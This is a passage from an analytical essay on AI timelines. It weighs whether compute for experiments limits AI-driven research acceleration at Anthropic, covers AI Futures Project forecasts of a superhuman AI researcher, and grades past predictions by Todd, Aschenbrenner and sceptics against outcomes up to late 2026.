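Researchers need compute to test their ideas. AI can write code for a thousand experiments, but a company may have the compute to run only ten. How much this matters depends on how easily extra labour can make up for scarce compute.

The table compares two cases in which compute for experiments stays fixed. The middle column uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour⁰·⁵⁵ × compute⁰·⁴⁵. The last column keeps these weights but treats labour and compute as poor substitutes, so the pace of progress is 1 ÷ (0.55/*L* + 0.45).

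| Increase in research labour | Pace of software progress, Greenblatt's formula | Pace if labour is a poor substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.5× | 1.4× |
| 10× | 3.5× | 2.0× |
| 100× | 12.6× | 2.2× |

The columns differ enormously once AI does most of the work, but they barely differ while it provides modest help, so no one could tell from experience before 2026 which is closer to the truth. In the last column, software progress never exceeds 2.2 times its old pace unless the company gets more chips, however capable AI becomes.

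Some data from OpenAI suggest a limit of this kind. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's researchers used about ten times as many tokens in November as in July, and that code per contributor rose about eightfold, while the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion because OpenAI's models are nearly as good as Anthropic's, so if AI had doubled the pace at one company, the effect should be obvious at the other.

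A shortage of chips would produce a flat number of experiments. But the count doesn't measure how large or well chosen the experiments were, and better choices are the main reply to the objection. If AI can predict which ideas are likely to fail, a researcher learns more from the same compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, among other parts.

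METR's main finding is evidence against a tight limit. By Cotra's arithmetic, doubling overall progress requires software progress to run at 2.5 to 3 times its old pace, which is above the ceiling in the last column. Either experiments constrain progress less than that column assumes, or Anthropic's compute for experiments also grew faster than before.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for the second possibility. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute to test their ideas. Under Greenblatt's formula, if labour and research compute both triple, software progress also triples, and compute accounts for 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli concludes that AI itself accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, compared with METR's figure of 80%.

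METR's confidence about training compute doesn't answer Tadepalli's argument, because compute for experiments is separate. A better reply is that research compute was already growing before October 2025, and steady growth can't explain a change of pace. The argument works only if that growth sped up, and Anthropic hasn't published enough to show that it did. Also, if Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made experiments more worthwhile, some of their effect is indirectly due to AI.

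The split matters for timelines because chips are harder to multiply than AI labour. The larger the share that comes from research compute, the sooner limits on money and chip production would end the acceleration.

### From a faster pace to a date

The AI Futures Project thinks METR's assessment points to automated research within about a year. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. They get roughly this figure by attributing 80% of the increase in speed to AI. Their own model gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November 2026, even with the inputs of Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines of the group.

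They forecast a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They used several simple methods and then a filtered version of their full model:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
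| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend how much each ECI point adds to the research speed-up | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's reported speed-up exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's model of a software feedback loop | some time in 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Most of these methods don't account for automation speeding up progress further, so their dates could be too late. All the forecasters chose 2027 as the likely year, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

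As with the group's earlier forecasts, the agreement among the methods is weak evidence, because most of them rely on the same year of fast progress at one company or on what its staff say about their own productivity. The date from Davidson's model depends on the disputed assumption that the software loop sustains itself.

The February date is the most fragile. The model gave the observation behind it less than a 4% chance, so the runs that match that observation are unusual, with inputs that produce very fast growth. The forecaster can trust those runs or conclude that something is wrong with the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in the model but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to show only a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

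The starting figure is also uncertain. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's progress were actually 1.3 times as fast as before. In that case, if AI were responsible for 80% of the increase, it would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.24.

Naam objects that the forecasts rely on benchmarks that exaggerate what AI can do in real research. A projection from the ECI gives the best model of September 2026 an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. OpenAI and Google report figures of about 12 and 9 minutes for their own internal work, which are 133 and 177 times shorter. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. Naam has no comparable data for Anthropic, which may be far ahead. His comparison is a good reason to doubt that rising scores carry over fully to research, but it doesn't rule out the acceleration METR found.

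### One speed-up for each company

nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic sped up but doubts that AI's help with research was the cause. The rough doubling of the ECI's pace in 2024 came from OpenAI's models alone. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled a year later, in late 2025, and the change shows up on the public index as well as on AECI. After each break, progress seems to have continued in a nearly straight line.

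If AI's help had doubled the pace of research on top of the doubling from reasoning models, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024. But OpenAI and Anthropic each had only one doubling. nostalgebraist suggests that both doublings came from large-scale reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic reached that scale later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because the agents of the time were not good enough.

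This reading explains why METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes every developer. Including them all adds OpenAI's earlier speed-up to the baseline, which makes the baseline faster. Time horizons also fit this reading. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, estimated that they were growing about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would return to a slower pace once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. By November they were doubling every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year, so growth had neither slowed as predicted nor accelerated a second time.

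METR's finding about training compute is a weaker objection to nostalgebraist than it first appears. Early increases in reinforcement learning barely change a company's total training compute, so a very large shift between stages could occur even if the total stayed steady. However, METR saw Anthropic's figures for reinforcement learning and for the compute used at each stage, and still guessed that AI causes most of the current acceleration. nostalgebraist also has to explain why Anthropic's break came months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first reasoning model.

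Both could be partly right. METR thinks non-AI factors probably helped start the acceleration, and AI's help could have sustained it after reinforcement learning began it. dprkay finds that the scores also fit a one-time jump with Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies that a jump alone can explain the public models but not the unreleased ones that METR added. dprkay agrees that the pace also rose, and mentions hiring as another possible cause, since two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report named it.

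Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how much compute it used for reinforcement learning on each model. If that amount rose sharply in late 2025 and has since grown only as fast as total compute, while the faster pace continued, nostalgebraist's explanation would look strong. If it rose steadily through the break, AI's help would be the better explanation. Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI use, and what share of technical advances AI produced.

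Outsiders can test these explanations by watching OpenAI's pace of progress. OpenAI adopted large-scale reinforcement learning early, so if that fully explains the earlier speedup, its pace should not double again. If AI's help with research is the cause, OpenAI should speed up a second time as its own agents improve. The steep fall in its pretraining loss in 2026 might be the start of this second speedup, but gw has offered the more ordinary explanation that two years of delayed work arrived at once.

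AECI's future path should eventually also separate the two readings. After a one-time gain, scores would rise steadily at the new pace, while a strengthening loop would make them rise faster and faster. If the pace is now 29 points a year and stays there, scores will rise 14.5 points in six months and 29 in a year. If it instead doubles smoothly over the year, they will rise 17 points in six months and 42 in a year. A single score can easily be off by three points, so six months of new models probably wouldn't be enough to tell which is happening, but a year should be.

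## How the forecasts have fared

Some forecasts made by extending AI trends were for dates that have now passed, so comparing them with what happened is a direct test of extrapolation. The test is small because nearly all the forecasts of human-level AI itself cannot yet be checked.

### Eighteen months of predictions

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the central forecasts of several groups, and his own, with 18 months of results. He also checked whether outcomes fell within the ranges he had given in his own formal forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were the main exception, and slightly overestimated it.

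| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

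Todd expected faster progress than most on both tests, but actual progress was much faster still. Three of his formal forecasts were within his range, and the two that missed were underestimates. His forecast that the frontier companies would be earning $225 billion a year in revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also underrated small gains when benchmark scores were low. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as 10% to 20%, but he treated it as more like 10% to 12%. Both mistakes came from extrapolating too little, and he would probably have done better by extending the recent trend on the right scale.

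The biggest surprise was in mathematics. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to the Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wider gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

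Some forecasts have underestimated AI progress, but others have been accurate or too high. In a survey of forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for the best FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. The median was 20 points too low for Cybench, a hacking test, and 7 points too high for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament had especially underestimated AI. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had been about right overall on 32 milestones.

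Todd also judges company leaders generously. By his rule of thumb, what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. A threefold error is tolerable over six months but not over several years. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's March 2025 forecast that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. The end of 2026 was then 21 months away, so if progress took up to three times as long, AI could reach that level as late as mid-2030.

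A different set of predictions gives the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the loudest public claims about AI. Of the five it had settled by August, only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true. The other four were too optimistic, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Loud predictions tend to be extreme, whereas Todd mostly scored numerical forecasts from panels and surveys. Neither set is a fair sample of everything people predicted.

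### Aschenbrenner's projections

Aschenbrenner projected that training compute and algorithmic efficiency would each grow by about half an order of magnitude a year. At that rate, the compute used in the largest training run would rise from about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2026.

| Projection made in 2024 | Position in late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
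| Largest run of about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Largest known run about 5 × 10²⁶ | Behind, unless there are larger runs that outsiders don't know of |
| Algorithms gain 0.5 orders of magnitude a year | Estimates run from 0.3 to 1.7 | Too uncertain to score |
| A training cluster of 1 gigawatt in 2026 | Amazon's site in Indiana has about 1.1 gigawatts | On time |
| Models master GPQA, a graduate-level science test, within a generation or two | Scores above 90% | On time |
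| One company earns AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | Anthropic at about $65 billion in September | Late |
| Models can do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Not yet | Not due |

The largest known training run is about a third of the projected size, yet scores on GPQA, a science test, rose on schedule. Claude 3 Opus scored 60% when Aschenbrenner was writing. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, reports 88.4% for GPT-5 and 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and estimates that models took about 18 months to master the test. GPT-5 used roughly five times as much compute as GPT-4 and about a fifth as much as Grok 4.

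This ability therefore did not come from ever larger training runs. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) guessed that no leading company had yet done a run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which was then a year old. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, or under 0.7 orders of magnitude more than GPT-4. Most of the improvement must have come from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, and better algorithms and data.

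Aschenbrenner's forecasts of AI capabilities have held up better than his account of what would produce them. He deserves some credit for expecting longer reasoning to be one of the gains from "unhobbling", but the performance of reasoning models doesn't confirm his count of orders of magnitude. Physical compute contributed much less to these models than he projected, and nobody can measure whether the other sources in his count made up the difference.

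*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), a partly AI-written review, graded eight of Leopold Aschenbrenner's main predictions in June 2026. It rated three as on track and four as open or too early to grade. The only one it rated as clearly wrong was his prediction that open-source models would fade, which had nothing to do with compute.

### Dates that moved later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project has published the revisions to its forecasts in unusual detail. Its scenario *AI 2027* depicted AI taking over AI research in 2027, but the group was not confident of that year when it published the scenario. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained in April 2025 that 2027 was Kokotajlo's mode, or single most likely year, while his median had already moved to 2028. The median can be later than the mode because the forecast includes many possible late dates. In early 2026,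 several newspapers compared the old mode with a new median, which made the revision look larger than it was.

The table gives median dates for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Most of the dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The dates for April 2026 apply the shift of about 1.5 years that the project announced that month.

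| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

By November 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that such a system would arrive before 2028, if nobody deliberately slowed development. The forecast dates had moved two to four years later over nine months, and then over the next ten months became earlier than they had been at the start. The shift toward earlier dates is clearer over a longer period. Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2070 in 2018, and Lifland's was 2060 in 2021.

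Lifland lengthened his forecast in July 2025 after correcting errors in the group's model and after METR's trial found that AI had slowed programmers down. Kokotajlo thought events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

Greenblatt made a similar revision in August 2025. He had thought it plausible that bigger training runs and more reinforcement learning would bring a sudden jump that year, with models reaching a 50% time horizon of about eight hours. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. He cut his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and his probability of it by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

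Greenblatt was right that no jump had come, but progress then outpaced his new forecast. He expected time horizons to double about every 170 days, which would take them from GPT-5's level to about five hours in February 2026 and a 40-hour working week in July 2027. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR reported in November 2026 that the best models had reached about a working week, eight months ahead of his forecast.

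Part of the surprise was how much models' performance varied with the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* acknowledges having underestimated performance on software tasks that are easy to check. Models' time horizons on these tasks were about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, compared with an expected ratio of about four. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, time horizons were a third to a half as long as on METR's.

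The August 2025 revisions were also connected. Kokotajlo moved his median to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt, whose reasoning he broadly endorsed. When several well-known forecasters lengthen their timelines in the same month, they may be responding to the same piece of evidence and to each other.

### Sceptical forecasts

Sceptics who argue only that a trend can't be trusted have made no forecast to score, but others have been more definite. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made a prediction about progress in mathematics that the critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". The kind of progress Schmidt predicted then happened. Ord's expectation of slower progress had also not come true by late 2026.

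Other failed predictions were about business. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* checks a November 2024 talk in which Zitron, a widely cited critic of AI, called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that firms such as Google no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025 and 30% year on year in the first half of 2026. Revenue at Alphabet, Google's parent, rose 15% and 23% over the same periods. These results refute Zitron's claims about the companies but are weak evidence about AI, since both companies earn most of their money from advertising.

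Sceptics were right that AI would not soon transform the whole economy. It has had no large effect on output or employment so far, as forecasters generally expected. But this hardly favours the sceptics, because many people with short timelines expected the same. Todd argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but also wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. Sceptics can also cite the failures on AI Forecast Ledger's list and Carey's 2018 warning that compute could not keep growing tenfold a year.

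The most important sceptical forecasts are not yet due. The Redwood Research post on Anthropic's forecast predicts that the forecast will have clearly failed by mid-2027, so this prediction will be one of the first to be settled. Erdil's forecast of a 30% chance that AI will automate all remote work within ten years can't be scored until the mid-2030s, and even then a single outcome would be weak evidence of whether 30% was the right probability.

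Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind before the evidence he had asked for came in. In June 2025, he thought it was hard to get humanlike labour out of language models because they could not learn on the job (Patel, 2025). He also rejected the claim that, even if AI progress stopped, existing systems would transform the economy more than the internet had. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports, among the reactions to METR's assessment of Anthropic, that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

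Patel, a careful doubter, has changed his view considerably, but that doesn't settle whether he was wrong in 2025. No published test has shown that models can accumulate knowledge of a workplace as an employee does. Mowshowitz complains that many of the November revisions only corrected an earlier failure to update, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already described much of what METR found. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, which is lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate.

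### How much a short record can show

Most of the successes for extrapolation share a cause, so they are weaker evidence for the method than the same number of independent successes would be. Suppose someone starts with even odds that extending the trend is a sound method, and thinks a fast rise in scores is twice as likely if the method is sound. One such success raises the odds to 2 to 1, and ten independent successes would raise them to about 1,000 to 1. But if reinforcement learning and longer reasoning pushed up all ten scores, the ten together would raise the odds to little more than 2 to 1.

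Forecasters also change what they forecast. In 2025 the AI Futures Project forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. It later switched to a slightly weaker milestone, the "automated coder", and in November 2026 it focused on a superhuman AI researcher. Since August 2026 its forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This is reasonable, but a missed date will no longer count clearly against the model if governments or companies slow development.

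The same problem affects the group's grading of *AI 2027*. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August the AI Futures Project raised this to between 70% and 90%, but it had dropped some older predictions, including benchmark scores for mid-2025. On one of those benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, the best score was 74.5%, well short of the scenario's 85%. Some of the increase may therefore come from the change in which predictions were graded. The group also acknowledged that China had not consolidated its AI projects as the scenario described.

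The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% average mainly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. On the group's own estimates, the speed-up of AI research, the measure that matters most, was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Nine months after the February grading, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment that this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. A reversal that large probably reflects poor measurement as well as real progress.

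In an earlier tournament that Open Philanthropy reviewed, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. *AI 2027* later underestimated revenue. It projected that its leading company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Most forecasters also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Revenue and workplace use are better evidence of usefulness than a mathematics score, but assisting with 5.7% of tasks is still far from doing a whole job.

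AI companies' compute grew several-fold a year during the period these forecasts cover, so none of them has yet been tested in a slowdown.
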